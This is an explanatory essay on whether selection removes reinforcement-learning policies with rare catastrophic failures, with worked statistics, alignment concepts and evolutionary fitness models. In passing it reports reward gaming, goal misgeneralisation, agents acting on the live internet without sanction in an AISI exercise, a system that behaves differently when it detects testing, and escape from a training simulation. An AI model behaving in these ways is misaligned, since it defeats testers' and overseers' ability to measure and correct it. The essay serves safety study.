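# Whether selection against policies with rare catastrophic failures is overfitting or an alignment problem

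## The argument and the example used to test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Training makes behaviour that earns a high reward more common. Chance affects the score on any single attempt, so designers usually aim for a high average reward. However, a system that earns a moderate reward every time can have the same average as one that does slightly better on nearly every attempt but fails catastrophically on rare occasions.

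One argument about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) holds that training tends to weed out systems with rare catastrophic failures, much as evolution might weed out reckless animals. Training would then produce systems more cautious than their designers wanted. The rival view is that any such effect is ordinary overfitting, in which the system learns the wrong behavior from too few attempts that happen to be unrepresentative.

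### Two policies with the same average

A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The return is the total reward from one attempt at a task. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives the usual formula, R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The expected return is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

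Policy A, the steady policy, returns 1 on every attempt. Policy B, the risky policy, returns 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 with probability 0.01. B's expected return is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−98) = 1.98 − 0.98 = 1,

the same as A's. The difference shows up in the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A's variance is 0. B's is

0.99 × (2 − 1)² + 0.01 × (−98 − 1)² = 0.99 + 98.01 = 99.

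Nearly all of that comes from the one attempt in a hundred that goes wrong. The bad end of a distribution, called its downside tail, differs from its variance. A mirror image of B would return 0 on 99 attempts in a hundred and 100 on the other. It would have exactly the same mean and variance as B, but it would never do anything terrible.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Average of the worst 1% |
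|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady) | 1 always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (risky) | 2 (99%) or −98 (1%) | 1 | 99 | −98 |
| Mirror image of B | 0 (99%) or 100 (1%) | 1 | 99 | 0 |

*Safe Exploration* points out that a policy with a small variance can still carry a large risk. It bases its notion of risk on unsafe states that the agent should avoid, regardless of how much the returns vary.

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) notes that expected return is the typical objective in reinforcement learning, then studies objectives that also include variance. Someone who ranks options by average outcome alone is risk-neutral and has no reason to choose between A and B, while someone who is risk-averse prefers the less variable of two options with the same average. Because A and B are exactly tied, a process that reliably ends up with A must be responding to something other than the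 average. If B's good result were 2.01 instead of 2, its mean would be 1.0099 and a risk-neutral judge would have to pick B.

Near-ties of this kind are easy to build. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) uses a modified version of CliffWalking, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each move has some probability of slipping in a random direction, so the agent is more likely to fall on the shortest route than on a detour. The researchers tuned the slip probability and the discount factor until the two strategies had similar expected returns. They then compared REINFORCE, a standard method that trains on average return, with their own method, which takes the whole distribution of returns into account. The two trained policies earned almost the same on average, 0.484 and 0.479, but the REINFORCE policy fell more often. This is some evidence against the view that ordinary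 training removes risky policies on its own, though it comes from one small grid and a comparison with a method designed for caution.

### The argument in five premises

Selection here means any process, including evolution and training, that makes some policies more common or more probable according to their results.

1. The steady policy and the risky policy have equal average reward.
2. Selection acts on the results that policies actually obtain, not on their averages.
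3. The risky policy's rare losses therefore count against it.
4. What survives is more cautious than the stated objective.
5. This gap is an alignment problem.

Premise 1 is true by construction. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since a training run contains a finite number of attempts and a learner can only estimate the average from those.

Premise 2 alone doesn't justify the argument's "therefore". Compared with A, B gains 1 on each good attempt and loses 99 on each bad one. Over a long run at the stated odds, ninety-nine gains offset each loss, so selection that simply adds up results would favor neither policy on average. Over a short run, B will often look better, because it beats A on any single attempt with probability 0.99. Premise 3 therefore needs a mechanism that makes the loss weigh more than the gains that offset it. For example, a learner may abandon an option after one bad result,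 and a lineage that dies out cannot win back its losses later. But any such mechanism has to be shown to operate in the process under discussion.

Premise 4 is about behaviour. A population of steady policies behaves cautiously on the tasks that shaped it, but this does not establish that any of those policies has a general aversion to risk that would show up on other tasks.

Premise 5 is a value judgement, and some researchers would welcome the result it describes as a problem. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that companies should train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the system gives up $10 in expectation for certainty. Choosing A over B gives up nothing in expectation, so on this view a drift towards A looks like a gain in safety without that sacrifice.

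One answer to this uses the mirror image of B, a policy with an occasional return of 100 instead of −98. If selection works against variance in general rather than disasters in particular, it will discard this policy as readily as B. Designers who wanted a system to look for rare discoveries would mind that a good deal, and would also mind not having known about it.

### The exchange behind the argument

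The five premises are a reconstruction, not any particular author's stated position. The closest thing to a source is the discussion under Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI alignment and other subjects. Ringer argues that people misdescribe reinforcement learning when they say a model wants or receives reward. In the basic version of the method, the training program scores a batch of attempts and then uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, to make the high-scoring actions more likely. He compares this to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving dogs biscuits for sitting.

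One commenter agreed but thought that the picture of selection could mislead too, because gradient descent favours networks at the bottom of broad basins, where somewhat different parameters still give fairly good results, rather than picking freely from all the networks that would score well. So if two policies earn equally good reward, but a slightly less competent version of one does extremely badly, training is less likely to arrive at that one, which the commenter called "more risky". Another reader quoted the remark and replied, "This is just over-fitting too."

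That exchange resembles the present dispute, but it uses "risky" in a different sense. An agent that walks along a cliff edge and never missteps gets the same return every time, so its variance is zero, yet a slightly clumsier copy would fall. If an agent instead bets its points on a coin toss, its returns vary widely, but a clumsier copy does no worse. The commenter's remark applies to the cliff walker, and the five premises apply to the gambler. Both senses apply when the ground is slippery, as in CliffWalking, because random slips make returns on the edge route vary even for a skilled walker.

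A later reply in the same thread matters more for premise 3. Ringer explained that by "selection pressure" towards a model he generally meant that the model would score highly on the reward, not that training was likely to reach it, which he considered very much an open question. A and B score equally, so only the second sense can separate them, and applying it requires looking at how a particular process moves from one policy to the next. Another participant added that a model may have very high reward while all the models near it have low reward, in which case training has no path to it.

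### Two questions in one dispute

The one-line reply about overfitting can be developed into a serious objection. A training run samples a finite number of attempts, so by chance B's failures may turn up more often than one time in a hundred. The learner then scores B lower and prefers A. In a longer comparison, the failure rate settles near its true value, B's measured average settles near 1, and the preference for A fades. On this reading, the gap in premise 4 is a sampling accident that more data would remove.

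People who argue about this usually disagree about whether selection works against B at all, or about what to call the effect where it exists. The first is a factual question, and its answer may differ from one selection process to another. The second is a question of naming, so someone who agrees that B disappears may still reject the word "alignment".

The name matters because different names suggest different remedies. A sampling accident should shrink as the number of attempts grows, but in at least one known case a preference for the steadier option does not. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, a simple and widely used rule that mostly takes the action with the best record so far and occasionally takes one at random. When actions have the same expected payoff, the probability that the rule settles on the less variable one approaches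 one under a wide range of conditions. This is close to premises 1 to 4, though it covers only single actions and one kind of learner. Running the learner longer strengthens the preference in this case, so a lack of data cannot fully explain it.

The reader who applied the word "overfitting" to risky policies used it broadly, suggesting that a model built from papers published before 2010 might be overfitting if tested on later ones. If the word is used that broadly, it covers almost any failure of a trained system in new conditions, and no one can tell from the label whether a larger sample would help.

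### What the competing labels mean

Overfitting, in the narrower and more useful sense, means doing better on the training sample than on fresh cases from the same distribution because the learner fitted chance features of the sample. A network that memorises its training photographs will label those correctly but make more mistakes on new ones from the same camera. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on a reward learned from people's judgements), Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. In over-optimisation, the model improves on the measured objective, even on held-out data, but that objective is a poor measure of what people wanted.

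Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy faces in training and those it faces in use. Suppose B fails one time in a hundred during training and one time in ten after release. Its expected return drops from 1 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−98) = −8, while A's stays at 1. No amount of extra data from the training conditions would have revealed this drop.

Reward misspecification is a failure of the reward to express what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a game-playing agent that scored on average 20 percent higher than human players through behaviour its designers did not want, and attributes this to imperfect but easily measured proxies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) observe in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that rewards learned from data also always contain some error. In the running example, −98 might stand for an accident that the designers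 would not have accepted whatever the benefit. In that case, the tie between A and B is the mistake, and a process that removes B helps the designers.

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations. Ringer's post retells the best-known example, an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. The training reward was equally consistent with "go to the coin" and "go right". The agent began to fail when the coin moved, and more levels with the coin on the right would not have shown which goal it had learned, although the sceptical reader again called the failure overfitting.

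Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion that training uses to choose between systems the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and the game-playing agent above is an example of this failing.

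A trained system may itself search through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an internal objective. Inner alignment is the task of making that internal objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger of a mismatch with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but pursuing the objective "reach something red" earns just as much reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the red objects.

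Premise 4 describes a gap between the expected return and what survives selection. Under the 2019 definition, this gap is an inner alignment problem only if the surviving policy contains a search with its own objective. A policy that behaves steadily out of fixed habit has no such objective. Researchers dispute how broadly the terms should apply, but anyone who asserts premise 5 has to say which kind of policy they mean.

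## What a limited sample shows of a rare failure

On the overfitting account, training drops B because B happened to fail too often in the sample. But in a short run, B usually doesn't fail at all, so it looks better than A.

### Comparing A and B over n trials

Suppose a learner tries each policy n times and keeps the one with the higher average. If B fails k times, its average is

[2(n − k) − 98k] / n = 2 − 100k/n,

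and A's is always 1. B therefore wins whenever k is less than n/100. Below 100 trials that takes a clean record, which B has with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Trials of each policy | Chance that B has a clean record and wins | B's average with no failure | B's average after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2 | −8 |
| 30 | 74% | 2 | −1.33 |
| 69 | 50% | 2 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 37% | 2 | 0.99 |

After ten trials, about nine learners in ten would choose B and expect a return of 2 per attempt. On fresh attempts they would average only 1, which is overfitting in the narrow sense. A learner that chose A would see no such drop, because A returns 1 both in the trials and on fresh attempts.

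B's average score over all possible samples is still exactly 1. Most samples make B look better than it is, but a few give it a very bad score that balances the rest, so the estimate is unbiased.

B can win even if its true mean is lower than A's. If B failed in 2% of attempts, its true mean would be 0, one point below A's, but it would still win a ten-trial comparison 82% of the time. So ordinary overfitting to a small sample tends to keep the risky policy, the reverse of what the argument claims.

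The exception is between 69 and 99 trials, where A is more likely to win because B will probably have failed at least once, and one failure is enough to put it behind. The margin can be tiny (0.01 at 99 trials). At 101 trials B can fail once and still lead, so its chance of winning jumps to 73%. That chance then declines until 200 trials, jumps again, and continues this pattern with smaller and smaller swings around one half. Sampling error therefore explains the loss of B only if the learner's number of trials falls in a range where A is more likely to win, or if the learner had bad luck.

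These figures also apply only if the learner gives each policy a fixed number of trials. If it drops B after B's first failure, the number of trials depends on the results, so the calculation is different.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Designers often train several candidates and keep the one with the best score. That score tends to overstate the candidate's true value, even if every score is an unbiased estimate. Decision analysts call this the "optimiser's curse". It happens because candidates that were lucky in the test are more likely to come first, and their luck doesn't carry over to later attempts.

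If we test ten steady candidates and ten risky ones 99 times each, any given risky candidate has only a 37% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99%. A risky candidate with no failures then ranks first with a score of 2, although its true mean is 1.

Longer tests shrink the overstatement. After 10,000 trials each, the best of the ten risky candidates would typically score about 1.15. But a steady candidate would still rarely rank first, because each risky candidate has nearly an even chance of scoring above 1, and at least one of the ten almost always does. When the true means are exactly equal, picking the best of many candidates favors those with high variance at any sample size.

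This changes when the true means differ. If the risky candidates earned 1.5 on a good attempt instead of 2, their true mean would be about 0.5. A ten-trial test would still rank one of them first almost every time, but a 10,000-trial test almost never would.

The mirror image of B, which has a rare return of 100, gives the opposite result when compared directly with A. With fewer than 100 trials, it loses to A unless the large gain has occurred, so after ten trials a learner would reject it 90% of the time. Here a small sample does select against the more variable policy, but the rare outcome it excludes is a benefit. A small sample mostly leaves out the rare outcome, good or bad, so it favours the policy whose rare outcome is bad over the one whose rare outcome is good.

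The number of candidates also matters. With ten mirror-image policies and ten trials each, there is a 63% chance that at least one policy gets the large gain, which brings its average to at least 10. With fifty such policies, the chance is over 99%. A designer who keeps the best of a large batch will therefore tend to keep a policy that got lucky, even though the same designer would have rejected it when comparing policies two at a time.

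### What a clean record establishes

A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three: zero failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the procedure. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean record of that length would turn up less than 5% of the time.

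A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

A 1% failure rate is also B's break-even point, where its mean equals A's. A designer who has seen only successes from B therefore needs about 300 of them to rule out, at this level of confidence, that B is worse than A. After ten successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate B's mean would be about −24, although its average over the ten trials would be 2.

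Even a very rare failure can happen regularly under heavy use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output with probability one in a million. It averages one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. A test of a few thousand queries would almost certainly produce no harmful outputs.

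### Estimating a rate from a few failures

Once some failures have occurred, a tester can estimate the failure rate itself, though a small count leaves a wide margin of error. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a cyber-security exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet targeting real people and organisations. The investigation found no evidence of resulting harm.

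Ten in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method. The rate varied widely between models. AISI's counts imply that 9 of the 10 were among 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other was among 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, but by the rule of three this only puts their combined rate below about 7%.

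Even the wide interval is too narrow, because the formula treats runs as independent. AISI reports that the cases clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that later agents used material an earlier one had left behind. The tests also took place with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. For both reasons, the 8.2% figure applies to this exercise and should not be used to estimate how often the models would do such things in ordinary use.

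### Three ways to fail occasionally

A 1% failure rate can arise in different ways, which call for different tests. B might fail by chance, with a 1% risk on every input. It might instead follow a fixed rule that always fails on a particular 1% of inputs and works on the rest. Or it might fail only under conditions that training did not include.

| How the policy fails | Does repeating one input reveal it? | Do more inputs from the training distribution reveal it? |
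|---|---|---|
| By chance, on any input | Yes, with enough repeats | Yes |
| Always, on rare inputs | Only if the input is one of the rare ones | Yes, with enough inputs |
| Only in conditions absent from training | No | No |

Counting failures over fresh inputs cannot distinguish chance failures from failures on rare inputs, because both produce a 1% failure rate. A tester can tell them apart by rerunning the inputs that failed. B will usually succeed on the rerun if it failed by chance, but will fail again if the input caused the failure.

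The calculations so far apply to both cases, provided the trials use fresh inputs. They don't bound the failure rate in conditions absent from training. For example, three million trials on dry roads without a failure can't be used to estimate how often a driving system fails on ice. A system that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently is an extreme case, because every additional test also has the feature that suppresses the failure.

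Evidence from language models suggests that chance failures are easy to underestimate. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

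More samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that. As with A and B, a ranking based on a small sample can reverse once the sample is large enough to include rare failures.

Whether a sample shows a rare failure depends on the wording of the request as well as on chance. The researchers asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing out a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. A tester who repeated the original request a million times would very probably have seen no harmful answers.

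### Splitting errors into a systematic and a variable part

Statisticians have long split prediction error into a part that stays the same and a part that varies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this split to ask how AI models fail. For each question they ran the same model repeatedly and applied the formula

error = bias² + variance.

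Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

In the running example, each success scores 1, each failure scores 0, and error is the squared distance from 1. If B has a 1% chance of failing on each input, its average score on any input is 0.99. Bias² is then 0.01² = 0.0001 and variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so variance makes up 99% of the error. If B instead always fails on one input in a hundred, its overall failure rate is still 1%, but the variance on every input is zero and bias makes up all of the error.

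The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For most multiple-choice tests, they used 10 different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set.

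The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. They also trained networks with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a simple function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

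The researchers drew 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and compared the results of averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. A system acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The study supports this for errors common enough to appear in 30 attempts. A failure with a 1% chance per attempt has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 attempts, and when none appears, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on its rate. So the results provide little evidence about whether very rare catastrophes would be systematic or random.

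### Estimating failures that have not yet occurred

Drawing three million samples to rule out a one-in-a-million failure takes a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each sample. One such method, importance sampling, makes the failure more common in the sample and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change.

Suppose a tester can run a modified version of B that fails half the time. Each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the average count per run is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is B's actual failure rate. The standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.01 after 100 ordinary runs of B, as large as the rate itself, but 0.001 after 100 runs of the modified version.

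Angell and colleagues built such modified models by adding a vector to a language model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the modified one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in ten thousand. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. It also works poorly if the modified model fails in different ways from the original, because the samples then contain little information about the original's failures.

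A second approach extrapolates from the inputs that came closest to failing. Two queries can both get a safe answer and still differ greatly in how likely they were to get a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood p the elicitation probability and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the scale of real use.

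In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries. The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. When forecasting the risk of the single riskiest query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. For most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful harmful answer.

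A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but simply counting failures in the sample would often have given an estimate of zero. The method's larger limitation is that it assumes test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues can extend the straight line to estimate how often rare failures occur in that distribution, but not under conditions the distribution leaves out.

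*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on AI alignment theory, proposes a way to estimate the risk of catastrophic failure without finding an input that causes it. In its setup, a model M suggests an action for each input x, and a detector C outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic. The method would estimate the probability that C(M(x)) equals 1 when x comes from a given distribution.

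The detector is a neural network, so the two together form one larger network with many layers. The method starts with a mathematical description of the whole input distribution and works out how each layer transforms it, instead of running individual inputs through the network. In the simplest version, the description at each layer is a bell curve in many dimensions, given by a mean and covariances. The estimate is the probability that the description at the last layer assigns to the output 1.

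In the centre's example of why this might work, the detector responds only when an action is extreme in 20 particular ways at once, and the internal features producing each of these are active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

The answer depends heavily on whether the features are independent. If all 20 always appeared together, the probability would be one in a hundred. Catastrophes may well involve features that occur together for a reason, so a usable method would have to find those links. The Alignment Research Center says that its approach had not yet outperformed methods based on importance sampling in its experiments, and that it does not know how to build a detector with the properties it needs. It also expects changes in the input distribution to complicate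 any use of the estimates. The approach is still being researched, so for now a tester who wants an estimate would use one of the sampling methods.

### When average performance is enough

A rare failure deserves this much attention only if its harm exceeds its contribution to the average. Suppose a company uses B a million times and can absorb each loss of 98. Its expected total is one million, with a standard deviation of about 10,000, or 1%. A gives exactly one million, so the company has little reason to care which policy it has.

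*Low-Stakes Alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, turns this into a general condition. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly in new conditions, its developers can correct it before the losses add up.

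In his formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from new data, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall relative to one that does what people want to stay below a constant times ρk√T. The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows.

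With ρ = 100, the gap between B's good and bad returns, and k = 100, the bound is 10 per decision over a million decisions, ignoring the constant. That is useless when a policy earns only 1 per decision. Over ten billion decisions, the bound falls to 0.1. If a single decision can destroy everything later decisions would have earned, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound provides no guarantee.

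Christiano's argument explains when average performance suffices, but it relies on a mathematical guarantee for a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks but offers no proof. He also points out that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because it can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. In that case the average measures the wrong thing, because the objective doesn't capture what people wanted.

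*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. Christiano judges a learner by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. If −98 stands for a catastrophe, A and B are no longer tied on this measure, because B risks one on every attempt and A never does.

Ordinary trial and error cannot teach a system to avoid something that must never happen. Christiano therefore assumes an overseer who can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and say whether it is catastrophic. Before each real attempt, the designers can then search every possible environment for one in which the system would cause a catastrophe, add that imagined case to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. This process eventually ends if the learner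 is competent, but the search is far too large to carry out.

Adversarial training is the practical substitute. A second system simulates the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Each success becomes training data for the first system, which is deployed only after it has survived a set number of rounds. This can be far more efficient than waiting for failures, but Christiano doubts that it would be enough by itself. Rounds without a catastrophe are still limited evidence, because they show only how the system handles attacks that this adversary can devise.

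The framework also assumes that some policy would avoid catastrophe in any environment. A commenter on the post objected that this is a strong assumption, because if the overseer judged only by what the system observes, an environment could display a disaster regardless of the system's actions, and no policy could pass. Christiano's informal definition partly answers the objection by requiring that the agent made a terrible decision and that its observations were plausible. But the overseer then has to judge decisions as well as results, which is harder when the system is more capable than the people who check it.

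*Online Learning 2*, a later post on the same problem, describes conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but notes that they are difficult to meet. One condition is a separate training phase in which failures do no harm. This condition fails if the system can escape its training simulation, because a failure during training then has real consequences.

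## When evolution selects against variance

A small sample usually makes the risky policy look better than it is, so sampling error alone doesn't explain why selection would remove it. Evolution might remove it because population growth multiplies across generations. One large loss can therefore outweigh many small gains, even when the gains add up to more than the loss.

### Growth that multiplies

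Suppose that animals inherit a strategy from their parents, and that all animals with the same strategy do equally well in any given generation. Let zₜ be the factor by which their number grows in generation t. After T generations, their number has grown by

z₁ × z₂ × … × z_T.

The typical growth factor per generation is the T-th root of this product, and its logarithm is the average of ln z₁, ln z₂ and so on. Over a long run, that average settles at its expected value, so the growth factor settles at

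G = exp(E[ln z]).

G is the geometric mean of z, which biologists call geometric mean fitness. If z equals a with probability p and b otherwise, then G = a^p × b^(1−p).

Compare a constant strategy that multiplies by 1.5 every generation with a variable one that multiplies by 1.6 with probability 0.9 and by 0.6 with probability 0.1. Their arithmetic means are equal, since 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.5. But the variable strategy's geometric mean is

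1.6^0.9 × 0.6^0.1 ≈ 1.45.

After 100 generations, ten of them bad, the variable strategy has about 3.5% as many followers as the constant one.

Both strategies still have the same expected number of followers, because a few lucky histories keep the variable strategy's average up. If it had no bad generation in 100, it would have about 635 times as many followers as the other strategy, but the chance of that is about one in 38,000. The chance that it is ahead falls from 90% after one generation to 35% after ten and 12% after a hundred. So a short run favours the variable strategy, as a short test favours policy B, but after a long run it is usually behind.

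The mirror image of the variable strategy multiplies by 1.4 with probability 0.9 and by 2.4 with probability 0.1. It has the same mean and variance, but its geometric mean is about 1.48. After 100 generations it typically has 22% as many followers as the constant strategy, compared with 3.5% for the strategy with rare bad generations. Multiplicative growth therefore selects against both kinds of variance, but more strongly against rare disasters than rare windfalls.

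The extreme case is a growth factor of zero. If each generation has a probability q of killing all of a strategy's followers, the strategy survives T generations with probability at most (1 − q)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. With q at 1%, the chance of survival is at most about 37% after 100 generations and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. Faster growth in good generations doesn't raise this limit. A strategy with a 99% chance of doubling its followers each generation and a 1% chance of losing them all has an expected growth factor of 1.98, yet it is certain to die out eventually.

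### Shared and independent risks

These results assume that a bad generation hits every follower at once, which economists call aggregate risk. A drought that kills all the plants that sprouted early is an example. Idiosyncratic risk hits members of a population independently, as when a hawk catches one forager in ten.

*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) starts from Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 result that a large population grows at the geometric mean under aggregate risk but at the arithmetic mean under idiosyncratic risk. If a million followers of the variable strategy face the risk independently, about 900,000 of them multiply by 1.6 and 100,000 by 0.6. The total comes to 1.5 million, give or take about 300. The population has almost no bad generations, so the penalty for variance nearly disappears.

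Real risks often fall between the two. If the growth factors of any two followers have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n followers is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

A large n removes the independent part and leaves ρσ². Even a weak correlation therefore limits how much averaging can protect a large population.

Applying this to policies A and B requires converting returns into numbers of offspring, which can't be negative. Suppose every animal starts with 98 units of food and has offspring in proportion to what it ends up with. An animal following A always ends up with 99 units, while one following B ends up with either 100 or none. If failures are independent, 1% of B's followers have no offspring in each generation, and the rest have 100/99 times as many as A's followers. These effects cancel exactly, so selection in a large population favors neither policy. If a failure instead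 hits all of B's followers at once, B has a 63% chance of dying out within 100 generations.

So in a large population, rare losses count against the risky policy (premise 3) when all its followers suffer them together, but not when each follower's losses are independent.

### Variance in a small population

Independent risks still carry a small penalty in a small population. Suppose two animals compete to fill the next generation. One always has 10 young, and the other has 20 or none with equal probability. The second animal's share of the young is two thirds when it has 20 and zero when it has none. On average it gets one third of the places, although both animals average 10 young. Doubling a brood doesn't double its share, because the young in a large brood also compete with each other.

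The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out approximations for both kinds of risk in the 1970s. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the number of offspring and N is the size of the population, effective fitness is about

- μ − σ²/N for independent risk within a generation;
- μ − σ²/(2μ) for shared risk between generations.

Only the within-generation penalty shrinks as the population grows. The between-generation formula approximates the geometric mean by expanding the logarithm around μ. For the strategy with growth factors 1.6 and 0.6, σ² is 0.09, so the formula gives 1.5 − 0.09/3 = 1.47, while the true geometric mean is 1.45. The formula also gives 1.47 for the mirror-image strategy because it ignores skew, the lopsidedness that distinguishes rare disasters from rare windfalls.

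*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) simulates evolution under independent risk. Each simulated agent inherits a number χ between 0 and 1. Once in its life, it plays a gamble that determines its fitness. The gamble pays 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so its mean is always 1 and its variance is 1/χ − 1. An agent with χ = 1 always gets 1, while one with a low χ usually gets nothing but occasionally wins a large payoff.

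The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times with a population of 100 and a mutation rate of 1%. If variance did not affect selection, the average χ should have stayed near 0.5. After 950 generations it was 0.69, a clear shift towards safer gambles. The shift was also clear in populations of 50, but weak or absent in populations of 5,000 and 10,000. Hintze and colleagues conclude that risk aversion evolves in this way only in populations of fewer than about 1,000.

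All three policies of the running example fit into this scheme. A corresponds to χ = 1. B, with its 98 units of food, corresponds to χ = 0.99, and its mirror image to χ = 0.01. Hintze and colleagues used a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura for the probability that a single newcomer's descendants take over a population:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where s is the newcomer's fitness advantage. The table applies it to one safe agent among 99 gamblers, with s set to Gillespie's penalty σ²/N. With no advantage, the chance would be 1%.

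| Gamble played by the other 99 | Variance | Penalty | Chance that the safe agent's descendants take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 0.99 (policy B) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.01% |
| χ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.3% |
| χ = 0.1 | 9 | 0.09 | 16% |

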